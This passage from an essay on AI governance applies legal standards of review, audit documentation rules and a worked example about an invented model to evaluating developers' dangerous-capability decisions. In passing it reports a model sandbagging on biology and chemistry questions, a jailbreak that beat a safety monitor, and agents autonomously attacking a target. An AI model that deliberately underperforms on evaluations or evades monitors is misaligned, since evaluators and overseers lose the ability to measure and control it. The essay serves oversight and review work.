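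That way of avoiding the Critical classification covers only half of the definition. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, and this half has no severity condition. Whether the Hugging Face attack met it depends on how hardened the target was and how much the agents worked out for themselves, which would have to be checked in the logs. Johnston also pointed out that the July models had clearly acted autonomously over a long period, so OpenAI's February reading would no longer exempt the company from the misalignment safeguards.

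### Levels of review

Predictions are where the choice of standard matters most, because the evidence leaves room for competent people to differ. The main options are these.

| Level | What the reviewer asks | What makes the decision fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full reassessment | Has the model crossed the threshold? | The reviewer reaches a different answer |
| Reasonableness of the outcome | Could a careful developer have given this answer? | The answer lies outside the defensible range |
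| Reasonableness of the justification | Do the developer's reasons and evidence support its answer? | A serious gap in the reasoning, even if the answer is right |
| Irrationality only | Is the answer so unreasonable that no sensible developer could give it? | Absurdity, or no real basis at all |

The two versions of reasonableness come from successive stages of Canadian law. Torys' *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes how courts reviewed decisions after the 2008 case *Dunsmuir*. A court reviewing for "correctness" did the analysis afresh, while one reviewing for "reasonableness" asked whether the decision fell within a range of possible, acceptable outcomes that could be defended on the facts and the law.

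*Vavilov* put more weight on reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies living under false names. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for children of diplomats and of other "representative[s] or employee[s]" of a foreign government. The Supreme Court held that the Registrar could not reasonably apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges and immunities, even though its words, read in isolation, seem to cover spies. According to Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions*, the court looks at both the reasoning process and the outcome, and a reasonable decision is justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the relevant law and facts. American courts apply a related test, hard-look review, to agencies.

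Irrationality review is much less demanding. In the English *Wednesbury* case, reported in 1948, a cinema company challenged a town's rule against admitting children on Sundays. The court let the rule stand and said it would intervene only against a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. An AI developer would fail this test if, for instance, it declared that a model posed no biological risk without testing it. Very few published risk judgments would fail, so the public would learn almost nothing from a pass.

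Given METR's split result, Anthropic surprisingly passes full reassessment but fails review of its justification. It passes full reassessment because METR weighed all the evidence available to it and also concluded that the risk was very low. It passes review of the outcome for the same reason, and it easily passes review for irrationality. It fails only on justification, because its staff survey could not support a claim of very low risk.

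In a full reassessment, the reviewer ignores the developer's reasoning, so a correct decision passes even if the developer's argument for it was bad. The levels of review therefore can't be ranked simply from strict to lenient.

Full reassessment is the better way to find out whether a particular model is dangerous, if the reviewer has the evidence to carry it out. But developers make these decisions repeatedly, often with the same methods, and a method that gave the right answer by luck for one model may fail for the next. A reviewer who will not review the next decision therefore has good reason to care about the developer's justification.

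### Matching the method to the standard

To apply a standard of review, a reviewer needs evidence suited to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, classifies outside assessments partly by whose methods the assessor uses. Confirmatory assessments examine the developer's own work, while robustness assessments test the model with methods the developer did not use.

An assessor can confirm a result by replication, which means running the developer's tests again and so fully reassessing a fact. The Forum recommends this for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The assessor needs a near-identical version of the model and complete records of prompts and scoring, and even then the answers will vary somewhat between runs. A faithful replication also repeats any flaw in the test's design. To find such flaws, assessors can review the methodology,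 for example by asking whether a hacking competition measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, but this review will miss mistakes that occur when the test runs.

The Forum's "holistic review" is the closest equivalent to *Vavilov*. The assessor traces the argument from the test results to the decision, looking for unstated assumptions, selective use of data and circular reasoning. The Forum's list of flaws also includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which is close to what the Midas Project alleged about long-range autonomy. Because holistic review depends on documents, which describe a system as its designers intended it, it can overlook problems like Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters.

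Robustness assessments supply most of what a reviewer needs for full reassessment. In an open-ended assessment, outsiders choose their own tests, as METR did when it evaluated Opus 4.6 independently. In adversarial testing, they try to break the safeguards. A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. The UK institute's jailbreak proved that skilled people could beat OpenAI's monitor, but finding nothing would have shown only that those testers failed in the time they had. With either method, outsiders who report results without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold have done only part of a full reassessment.

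According to the Forum, confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, with robustness work added for those near or past it. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts' time, but it depends on an estimate of how far the model is from the threshold. If the developer makes that estimate and is overconfident, the model gets a less thorough review. A reviewer should therefore run at least a few tests of its own before accepting that a model is far from the threshold.

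### When a second estimate helps

Full reassessment makes sense only if the reviewer's judgment is worth having, and it may not be. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when it is.

Suppose that someone could measure dangerous ability on a single scale. The developer's estimate misses the truth by $b$ on average, perhaps because of commercial pressure, and scatters around that average with variance $s_d^2$. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is $b^2 + s_d^2$. The reviewer's estimate has no bias but has variance $s_r^2$. Replacing the developer's estimate with the reviewer's reduces the error when

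$$s_r^2 < b^2 + s_d^2.$$

Suppose $s_d = 1$ and the reviewer, who has less time and less data, has $s_r = 1.5$. The reviewer's estimate is cruder but unbiased, so its error is 2.25, while the developer's is $1 + b^2$. The developer's estimate is therefore more accurate unless its bias $b$ exceeds $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12.

But a reviewer rarely has to choose one estimate and throw away the other. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best average weights each by the inverse of its variance, which here puts 69% of the weight on the developer's estimate and 31% on the reviewer's. The variance of the result is

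$$\frac{s_d^2 s_r^2}{s_d^2 + s_r^2} = \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 0.69,$$

which is lower than the developer's 1 and much lower than the reviewer's 2.25. The formula always gives a figure below both variances, so even a poor second estimate helps, provided that it is independent.

Pooling the two estimates with the same weights still beats using the reviewer's alone until the developer's bias $b$ exceeds the square root of $s_d^2 + s_r^2$, about 1.80. On this model, then, when the bias is between 1.12 and 1.80, a reviewer should use their own estimate if they must pick one, but give the developer's some weight if they can combine them.

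The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the developer's and reviewer's errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible average has a variance of 0.96, barely better than the developer's variance of 1. At a correlation of two-thirds, averaging gives no gain. A reviewer who didn't notice a correlation of 0.5 and kept the 69/31 weights would get a variance of 1.01, slightly worse than the developer's estimate alone.

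A developer and its reviewer are likely to make correlated errors when they use the same data. Buck, of Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence, and classes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysis. He suspects that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. That division may be practical, but the reviewer then inherits the developer's measurement errors. The model itself can also cause errors. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on questions about biology or chemistry. If nobody notices, everyone who relies on those answers will underestimate the model, and averaging their estimates will not correct the error. An independent test can therefore be more valuable than its precision suggests, because it may not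 share the errors in the existing data.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, which is wrong for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, and that delay prevents the harm. If the model has crossed the threshold with probability $p$, releasing it without extra precautions has an expected loss of $20p$. Taking precautions has an expected loss of $1 - p$, since the delay is wasted only if the model was below the threshold. Precautions have the lower expected loss when $20p > 1 - p$, which means when $p$ is above 1/21 (about 4.8%).

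A developer who is 90% sure a model is below the threshold should therefore still take precautions. "Probably below" is not enough, and neither is a "<50%" answer on a staff survey, because it includes probabilities high enough to warrant precautions as well as ones that are not. The "<1%" option METR proposed would be low enough to justify going without precautions if wrongly skipping them is up to 99 times as bad as taking them needlessly.

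This changes how much the errors in the earlier model matter. If errors follow a normal distribution and the reviewer has no other information, an unbiased estimate with the developer's precision ($s_d = 1$) must be about 1.67 units below the threshold before the chance that the AI model is over it falls under 4.8%. With the reviewer's precision, the estimate must be 2.5 units below. If the developer's estimates are one unit too low and nobody knows it, the chance at 1.67 units below is actually 25%. The developer's estimate is still more accurate than the reviewer's, because the bias is less than 1.12 units, but the AI model is about five times as likely to be over the threshold as it appears.

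OpenAI applied this sort of caution to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyberattack capability but not to its long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High for cyberattack, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also had no evidence that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, but in that case it held that the safeguards were not required, even though it had no robust test that could have produced such evidence. There may be a good reason to demand more proof for autonomy than for hacking skill, but OpenAI did not give one. A reviewer can spot an inconsistency like this without being able to measure autonomy any better than OpenAI can.

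The figure of 20 is arbitrary. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which suggests a far higher ratio. But a model can cross a threshold without anyone using it to cause such harm, which lowers the expected harm. Developers bear much of the losses from delay, while other people would bear most of the harm, so the reviewer has little reason to defer to developers here. The reviewer should at least ask at what probability the developer would have acted, and check that the decision is consistent with the answer.

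### How far deference is justified

The best-known argument for deferring to developers is their expertise. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their own systems deeply and that few outsiders combine skill in testing AI with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Judges often defer for a similar reason, because a judge trained as a lawyer isn't qualified to redo an epidemiologist's calculations. METR and SecureBio can be wrong, and they may know less than the developer about a particular model, but they test models professionally, so the judge's reason for deferring doesn't apply to them.

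Canadian courts no longer choose the standard of review based on expertise. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that courts start from reasonableness review because the legislature chose to give the decision to an administrative body, and that relative expertise matters only when a court applies the standard. No legislature has appointed OpenAI or Anthropic to decide which models are safe, though California's SB 53 comes closest. Johnston described it as asking developers to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and not violate it or lie about it. That may be a reason for California's courts to leave a developer's choice of thresholds alone, but it doesn't justify letting the developer judge whether it has kept to them.

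Developers also see more than outsiders. They have every log, every failed experiment and the people who ran them, while the Forum thinks assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". But the developer largely controls this gap, so if reviewers defer whenever the developer knows more, the developer benefits from sharing less. Buck describes how hard this is to fix. If assessors make a best guess about missing information, a company with surprisingly bad practices gains by keeping quiet. Assessors can instead mark companies down for silence, but then nobody can take their scores at face value. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies, gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found its ratings less credible.

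A more practical concern is that a slow review can hold back a model that would help people defend computer systems. OpenAI stresses that defenders need the same skills as attackers. But reviewers can do much of the work before the model is finished. The Forum says that methodology reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change its tests, and anyone could have asked what OpenAI's framework meant by "in conjunction with" at any time after April 2025. If a review does cause a delay, the cost ratio already includes it.

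Reviewers should take the argument about responsibility most seriously. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees them. If an outsider's estimate replaced theirs, the people who control the model could blame the outsider when something went wrong, and the outsider would have no power to fix it. This is a good reason for reviewers not to make the decision for the developer, but they can still reject the developer's decision without substituting their own. In *Kisor*, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the lower court's judgment and sent the case back to be reconsidered. A reviewer of GPT-5.3-Codex could likewise have asked OpenAI for the misalignment report that its framework seems to require, and let the company argue in that report that the model lacked autonomy.

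## The records a reviewer needs

A reviewer who reassesses a model from scratch could, in principle, ignore everything the developer wrote about it. Under any other standard, the reviewer has to know what the developer knew and thought. They need the evidence the developer had that day to judge whether a careful developer could have made the decision, and the developer's reasons to judge whether those reasons support it. A reasoning record is the set of documents, made at the time, that show the evidence, alternatives, dissent and reasons behind a decision. Without one, a reviewer must either redo the decision or take it on trust.

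### Reasons given at the time

American courts worked out the basic rule in a dispute about shares. Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC accepted that they had bought honestly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares into stock in the new company and made them surrender them at cost plus 4% interest. Its stated reason was that courts already barred people in positions of trust from making such purchases.

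In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on a rule it attributed to the courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court's majority found that courts had no such rule. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better reason, that the agency's long experience had shown how managers could exploit reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it acted, and the agency's action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

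The *Chenery* rule is stricter than courts' usual practice. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that appeal judges may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reason. The *Chenery* majority treated agencies differently because Congress had given the judgment to the SEC, so a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the SEC's decision for it.

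No similar rule stops METR from endorsing a developer's conclusion on other evidence, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. But part of the reasoning behind the rule still applies. People defer to an expert body because it has applied its expertise to the question, whereas in 1941 the SEC had only misread some court cases. A reviewer who defers to a developer's biologists should be able to see that the biologists made the judgment, and on what basis.

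The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result, and this time explained it from its own experience. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges don't have to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

The later case on timing concerned a plan for a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. By law, the Secretary of Transportation could fund the road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative route. He approved the road without explaining why the alternatives failed that test. When local citizens sued, the government produced sworn statements, written for the lawsuit, that he had made the decision himself and that it was supportable.

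In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court called affidavits prepared for the litigation "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back. It told the trial court to review the full record the Secretary of Transportation had before him when he made his decision. If that record didn't reveal his reasoning, the trial court could question the officials or let him prepare findings, but it had to view any late explanation critically.

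Together, the cases suggest that an AI developer may respond to a challenge by reconsidering its decision and writing a fuller justification, as the SEC did. The reviewer can then judge the new decision on the new reasons. But a justification written in October is poor evidence that the developer had good reasons for a release in September.

### The experienced outsider

Judges say little about how much detail is enough. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets a more exact test for auditors. Its standard *AS 1215* (2004) requires an auditor's file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. That person must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The idea came from government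 auditing. The PCAOB notes that the General Accounting Office already had a similar rule.

The outsider in this test is a specialist who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. For a biological weapons threshold, the equivalent would be a scientist who knows both microbiology and the testing of AI models. If such a person can't follow the file, it fails the test, even if the developer's staff could quickly explain it. The PCAOB lets auditors use oral explanation to clarify written evidence, but not to replace it.

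Several of the detailed rules would transfer well:

- Auditors must keep significant information that contradicts their conclusion, along with a record of what they did about it.
- They must document disagreements about the final conclusion on significant matters and how the team resolved them. A team member who still disagrees should put that in the file.
- The more judgment a task requires, the more they should write down.
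- They must close the file soon after issuing their report. After that they may add to it, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not delete anything.

The PCAOB recently cut the time for closing the file from 45 days to 14, according to the SEC.

The rule about judgment applies most directly to AI developers. It implies that Anthropic's documentation should have become fuller when its tests saturated and it relied on a staff survey instead. AS 1215 governs the auditor's working papers, not the company's. But AI developers run most of the tests themselves, so the duty has to apply to their files first, although an outside reviewer should keep a file that meets the same standard.

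### Safety cases

A complete file may still not explain why the evidence supports the decision. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil address this by writing a safety case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting them. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives novices no substantial help in making a pathogen. The evidence could be a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The argument would be that the harmless tasks used in the trial are about as hard as those involved in making a pathogen, and that the model performed as well as it could.

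Writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge. A microbiologist can dispute how difficult the tasks are, and an AI researcher can look for signs that the model performed below its ability. If either finds a problem, readers can see which claim it undermines.

Anthropic has moved towards this approach. Its current policy replaces fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" that risks are low. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

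A safety case presents the reasons for approval, so it can leave out rejected options, abandoned tests and colleagues' objections. A reviewer needs records of those as well.

### What to write down about a threshold decision

The record should start with the exact question and the version of the framework that posed it. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to Anthropic's log of changes, so "below the threshold" could mean something different in April and in June. Precise wording also helps reviewers judge the same question, even if they disagree about the answer. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a cyberattack threshold that a model reaches when it can solve, half the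 time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

Developers should list the tests they planned as well as those they ran, because the differences are often informative. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had replaced the autonomy tasks the policy specified. Some of its tests had also omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report, so a reviewer with that report could have checked this judgment.

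A developer should also record what would change its decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include explicit assumptions and lapse when a key assumption stops being true. A developer's own findings should follow the same rule, since a model can gain new tools within weeks of its release.

Here is how a short record might look for an invented model, Heron 3.

| Item | Entry |
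|---|---|
| Question | Does Heron 3 (build 3.0.4) cross threshold B-1 in framework version 2.2, "substantial help to people with basic biology training in making a known pathogen"? |
| Tests planned (2 March) | Laboratory question set. Ten-day attempt by outside specialists to obtain a usable protocol. Trial with 60 novices, half of them using the model, on harmless stand-in tasks. A gain of 15 points in the trial would count as substantial help. |
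| Tests run | Question set and specialists' attempt as planned. Trial reduced to 36 novices because the laboratory closed for two weeks. |
| Results | Questions: 71%, against an expert average of 64%. Specialists: no complete protocol. Trial: 31% of steps completed with the model and 27% without, a gain of 4 points (95% interval −9.5 to 17.5). |
| Assumptions | Heron 3 did not underperform deliberately. The stand-in tasks are about as hard as real ones. |
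| Stated probabilities | Chance that Heron 3 crosses B-1, from five assessors before discussion: 1%, 2%, 3%, 8%, 14%. Median 3%. We take precautions above 5%. |
| Alternatives rejected | Finishing the trial (three weeks' delay). Releasing with stronger filters meanwhile (would block some legitimate research). |
| Dissent | R. Osei (14%): the trial is too small to exclude the gain we said would matter. |
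| Decision | Not crossed. Release with standard safeguards. M. Lindqvist, head of safety, 9 April 2026. |
| What would change it | A 15-point gain in a later trial, signs of deliberate underperformance, or new laboratory tools for the model. Review by 9 July in any case. |

Much of the record's value is that an outside scientist could use it to find problems with this decision in a few minutes. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true gains that fit the trial's data, and it includes the 15 points that the developer had said would matter. With 60 novices and the same average gain and spread of scores, the interval would have been about −6.3 to 14.3, which excludes 15. The decision to cut the trial therefore mattered, and Osei's point is reasonable.

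Another difficulty is that the probabilities have a median below the 5% limit but a mean of 5.6%. Lindqvist may have had a good reason to prefer the median, but the entry doesn't give one, so the reviewer should ask. If the record had contained only the words "experts judged the risk to be low", the reviewer would not have known to ask.

### What developers have to write

Developers already promise, or must by law produce, several documents that cover some of this ground.

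| Document | What it should contain | What the rules let a developer leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Threats considered, test evidence, safeguards, remaining risk, why the benefits justify it | Unrun tests, individual estimates, dissent, rejected alternatives |
| OpenAI's capabilities and safeguards reports | Test results. For safeguards: routes to severe harm, how well the protections work, remaining risk, limits of the information | Individual estimates, dissent, what would reopen the decision |
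| Model reports under the EU Code of Practice | Why the risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, how the company decided, when the justification would stop holding | Unrun tests, dissent, rejected alternatives |
| Summaries under California's SB 53 | Risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators | The reasoning, and most of the evidence |

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release, so the full explanation can come well after the decision. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's staff must also look for weaknesses in each draft report. Their feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the policy does not require Anthropic to publish this feedback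 or give it to outside reviewers. METR saw internal reviews during its pilots, and later reviewers should insist on seeing them too.

OpenAI's reports go to its Safety Advisory Group, and its April 2025 framework says the company will document the group's decisions and reasoning. Outsiders normally see only what OpenAI puts in the system card. OpenAI writes a safeguards report only if it thinks its framework requires one, which is why critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release had no safeguards report on misalignment to examine.

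The EU Code comes closest to a full decision record, mainly because signatories must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. They send the report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market and, as METR's template reflects, update it when the risks change materially. The public may get only a summary. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but may do so in words, so "low" might mean 1% to one company and 10% to another.

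According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But summaries give a reviewer little to check. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years, but that duty doesn't cover the working papers behind it.

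None of the four clearly requires a developer to record which planned tests it dropped or which of its experts disagreed, though both records would be easy to add.

### Would the records be honest?

People who know that a reviewer will read their file may write a tidy story that has little to do with how they decided. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

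It helps if a reviewer can compare a developer's polished document with material that wasn't written for an audience, such as test logs and estimates collected before a meeting. For example, METR caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer because it saw details of the individual follow-ups as well as the total.

Fear of lawsuits is a harder problem. A memo that puts the chance of a dangerous mistake at 14% would help anyone who later sues the company, so a cautious lawyer may advise staff not to write it, or to send it to the legal department and claim privilege. The METR team inside Anthropic has no access to privileged material, so it may not see anything that goes through the lawyers. Developers could agree in advance to keep test results, estimates and dissent separate from legal advice. Reviewers can also apply *Chenery* and give no credit for reasons they aren't allowed to see, which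 gives companies a reason to disclose them. Some companies will probably still avoid recording or sharing their reasons, at least until a law requires the record.

Staff may also be less willing to disagree if their names are recorded. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but a scientist who thinks a probability estimate is too low isn't reporting a breach. For that kind of disagreement, the developer could collect estimates privately and identify the dissenter by role. The record needs to include the disagreements that remained after the meeting, but not every half-formed remark made during it.

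Record requirements can become burdensome. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the first *Chenery* case, warned that courts could bog agencies down "in a quagmire of minutiae", and the SEC reached the same result the second time, which suggests he had a point. But the Heron 3 entry would fit on a page, and most of its contents would exist anyway if the developer had done the work. The longer file behind it can vary with the stakes. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider both the risk of error and the amount of judgment involved when deciding how much to document. A model far below every threshold needs much less documentation than one for which five experts' estimates range from 1% to 14%.

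### What interviews add

American judges are reluctant to question officials about their thinking. If findings were made at the time of a decision, the U.S. Supreme Court requires a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before officials can be questioned. A safety reviewer has less reason to avoid such questions, since no court is intruding on another branch of government. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff.

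Interviews are most useful for finding out what was left out of the file. In the Heron 3 case, a reviewer might ask the laboratory manager whether anyone had proposed extending the trial, and ask each assessor separately whether they knew the planned release date when they gave their number. The people who ran the tests are often better witnesses than the executive who signed the decision, because they know which results looked odd. It also matters who picks the witnesses. Apollo's team at OpenAI, limited mostly to interviewing approved staff, might never meet OpenAI's equivalent of Osei.

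The reviewer should write up and date each interview, then look for documents that confirm it. If Lindqvist says in June that she considered the mean and had a reason to reject it, an April email saying so would confirm her account. Without one, the reviewer can report her explanation but should make clear that she first gave it in June.

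## Testing the reasoning, as courts test an agency's

A reviewer with a good record still has to tell a bad argument from one they merely disagree with. American judges face this problem when someone sues a federal agency over air pollution or reactor safety, because the agency usually knows far more about the subject than the judge does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a judge set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under hard-look review, the judge applies this standard by checking whether the agency considered what mattered and explained its choice. The choice doesn't have to be the best one.

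### The airbag case

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with restraints that work even if nobody buckles up. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic seatbelts, which stay fastened to the door and close around the passenger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the department's car safety rules, estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

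NHTSA cancelled the requirement in 1981. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, so the cost of about $1 billion was not justified. State Farm, an insurer, sued.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had made at least one serious mistake, which was failing to consider requiring airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, airbags were the obvious solution, and NHTSA still considered them effective. Writing for the Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) observed that NHTSA's explanation contained not one sentence about that option. The car industry's lawyers offered reasons against it, such as that airbags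 were difficult to fit in small cars. White disregarded these reasons under the *Chenery* rule because they weren't NHTSA's own. He added that an agency need not consider every alternative anyone can think of, but that airbags were already in the rule NHTSA was cancelling.

The justices split five to four over the belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. White accepted this, since judges should be very hesitant to overrule experts on how far a study generalises. But he thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Many people wore belts only some of the time,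 and they might well wear automatic ones more often. NHTSA could conclude that the effect was small, but it had to consider it first.

Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA's explanation of this point was adequate, though "by no means a model". Judges who apply hard-look review to the same document can therefore disagree about whether its reasoning is adequate.

The industry also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits justified canceling the rule. White agreed that an agency may act before the evidence is conclusive. But it must explain the evidence it has and how that evidence leads to its choice, and it should generally say why it didn't look for more first. An AI developer that says only that the science is uncertain has done none of this.

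### Four questions about a threshold decision

White listed four grounds on which a court would normally find an agency's rule arbitrary. Each can become a question for a developer.

| Ground in *State Farm* | Question about a threshold decision |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider | Did the developer rely on anything that its framework doesn't treat as relevant? |
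| The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | Did the developer overlook something that could change the answer? |
| The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence | Do the developer's test results contradict its explanation? |
| The decision is too implausible to put down to a difference in view or to expertise | Could a competent expert believe this? |

Suppose the developer of Heron 3, the invented model with the one-page record, announces, "Our tests showed that Heron 3 gives no serious help with biological weapons." A reviewer could use the record to answer all four questions.

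**Irrelevant factors.** The question under the framework is whether the model gives substantial help to people with basic biology training. Customer demand and a rival's launch date are irrelevant to that question. The record does mention that finishing the trial would have caused a three-week delay. The delay seems to have affected how much evidence the developer collected, not how it interpreted that evidence, so it is probably not an irrelevant factor in White's sense. But the developer should have explained why it couldn't wait three weeks.

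The developer overlooked Osei's objection that the trial was too small, which appears in the record without an answer. For someone with no prior view of how much the model helps, the trial leaves about a 5% chance that the true gain is 15 points or more. That is roughly the probability above which the developer had promised precautions. A full trial with the same average and spread would have lowered the chance to about 2%, so Osei's objection could have changed the decision. The developer might have replied that outside specialists had failed to get a complete protocol from the model, which made a large gain less likely, but it didn't.

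**Contradicted by the evidence.** The trial could not exclude a 15-point gain, so it did not "show" that the model gives no serious help. The developer could accurately have said, "We found no clear evidence of serious help." Heron 3 also beat the expert average on the laboratory questions, but the developer could reasonably say that answering questions is different from helping a novice at a bench. A reviewer should be as reluctant to reject that judgment as White was to reject NHTSA's reading of its surveys.

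White also required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The developer never explained why it used the median of its assessors' estimates instead of the mean, which was over its limit.

Heron 3's developer easily passes the implausibility test, because three of its five assessors put the chance of crossing the threshold at 3% or less.

The finding fails because the developer didn't answer Osei, overstated its trial and didn't justify using the median. Heron 3 may still be safe. METR likewise rejected Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 while accepting its conclusion.

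### How hard courts look

The Court has been strict about unanswered objections like Osei's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts between states. It chose controls by estimating the point at which further spending across 23 states would bring little extra benefit. Commenters warned that this point might move if some states dropped out. The EPA responded with a clause continuing the plan in whichever states remained. Court orders then kept the plan out of 12 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions it had targeted.

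In 2024 the Court paused the plan by five votes to four. Because the case concerned a temporary pause, the Court decided only that the challengers would probably win. Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted in the opinion that the clause proved the EPA knew about the problem, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation" (*Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, FindLaw). Heron 3's developer made a similar mistake when it recorded Osei's dissent without responding to it.

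Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented from the decision, writing that the EPA would have issued the same plan for fewer states, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan*. Neal Fortin complains in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the Court faulted the EPA over "a single oblique reference" in one comment. If he is right, agencies have to guess which remarks a judge will later find important.

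Courts are more lenient about scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, decided eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court voted 8–0 to uphold the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that certain nuclear wastes, once permanently buried, would release no radiation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) wrote for the Court that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

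Predicting whether a model could help someone build a weapon is surely at the frontiers of science, so a developer might expect the same deference. But Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* explains that the Court also relied on the Commission's conservative estimates of the risks and its disclosure of the scientific uncertainty. A developer that hides its uncertainty has a much weaker claim to deference. Developers may also present choices about acceptable risk as scientific predictions to get a gentler review.

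Thin data can be enough if the agency is honest about it. For 17 years, an appeals court blocked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from relaxing its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasting stations in the same area. In three of four cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021), the same two judges ruled against the FCC because the record lacked answers to their questions about ownership by women and minorities.

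In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the FCC's changes to its media ownership rules, although the agency had only crude counts of minority-owned outlets and no figures on ownership by women. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the FCC had admitted the gaps, repeatedly asked the public for better data and explained why it read two critical studies differently. The law imposed no general duty to commission new studies.

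A developer can't rely on *Prometheus* to the same extent. Anyone could have counted the owners of television stations, so the FCC's conclusion gained some support when nobody sent it contrary data. Few outsiders can test an unreleased model, and those who do need the developer's permission. The absence of contrary evidence therefore supports a developer's conclusion much less, especially if the developer could have collected more evidence itself in three weeks.

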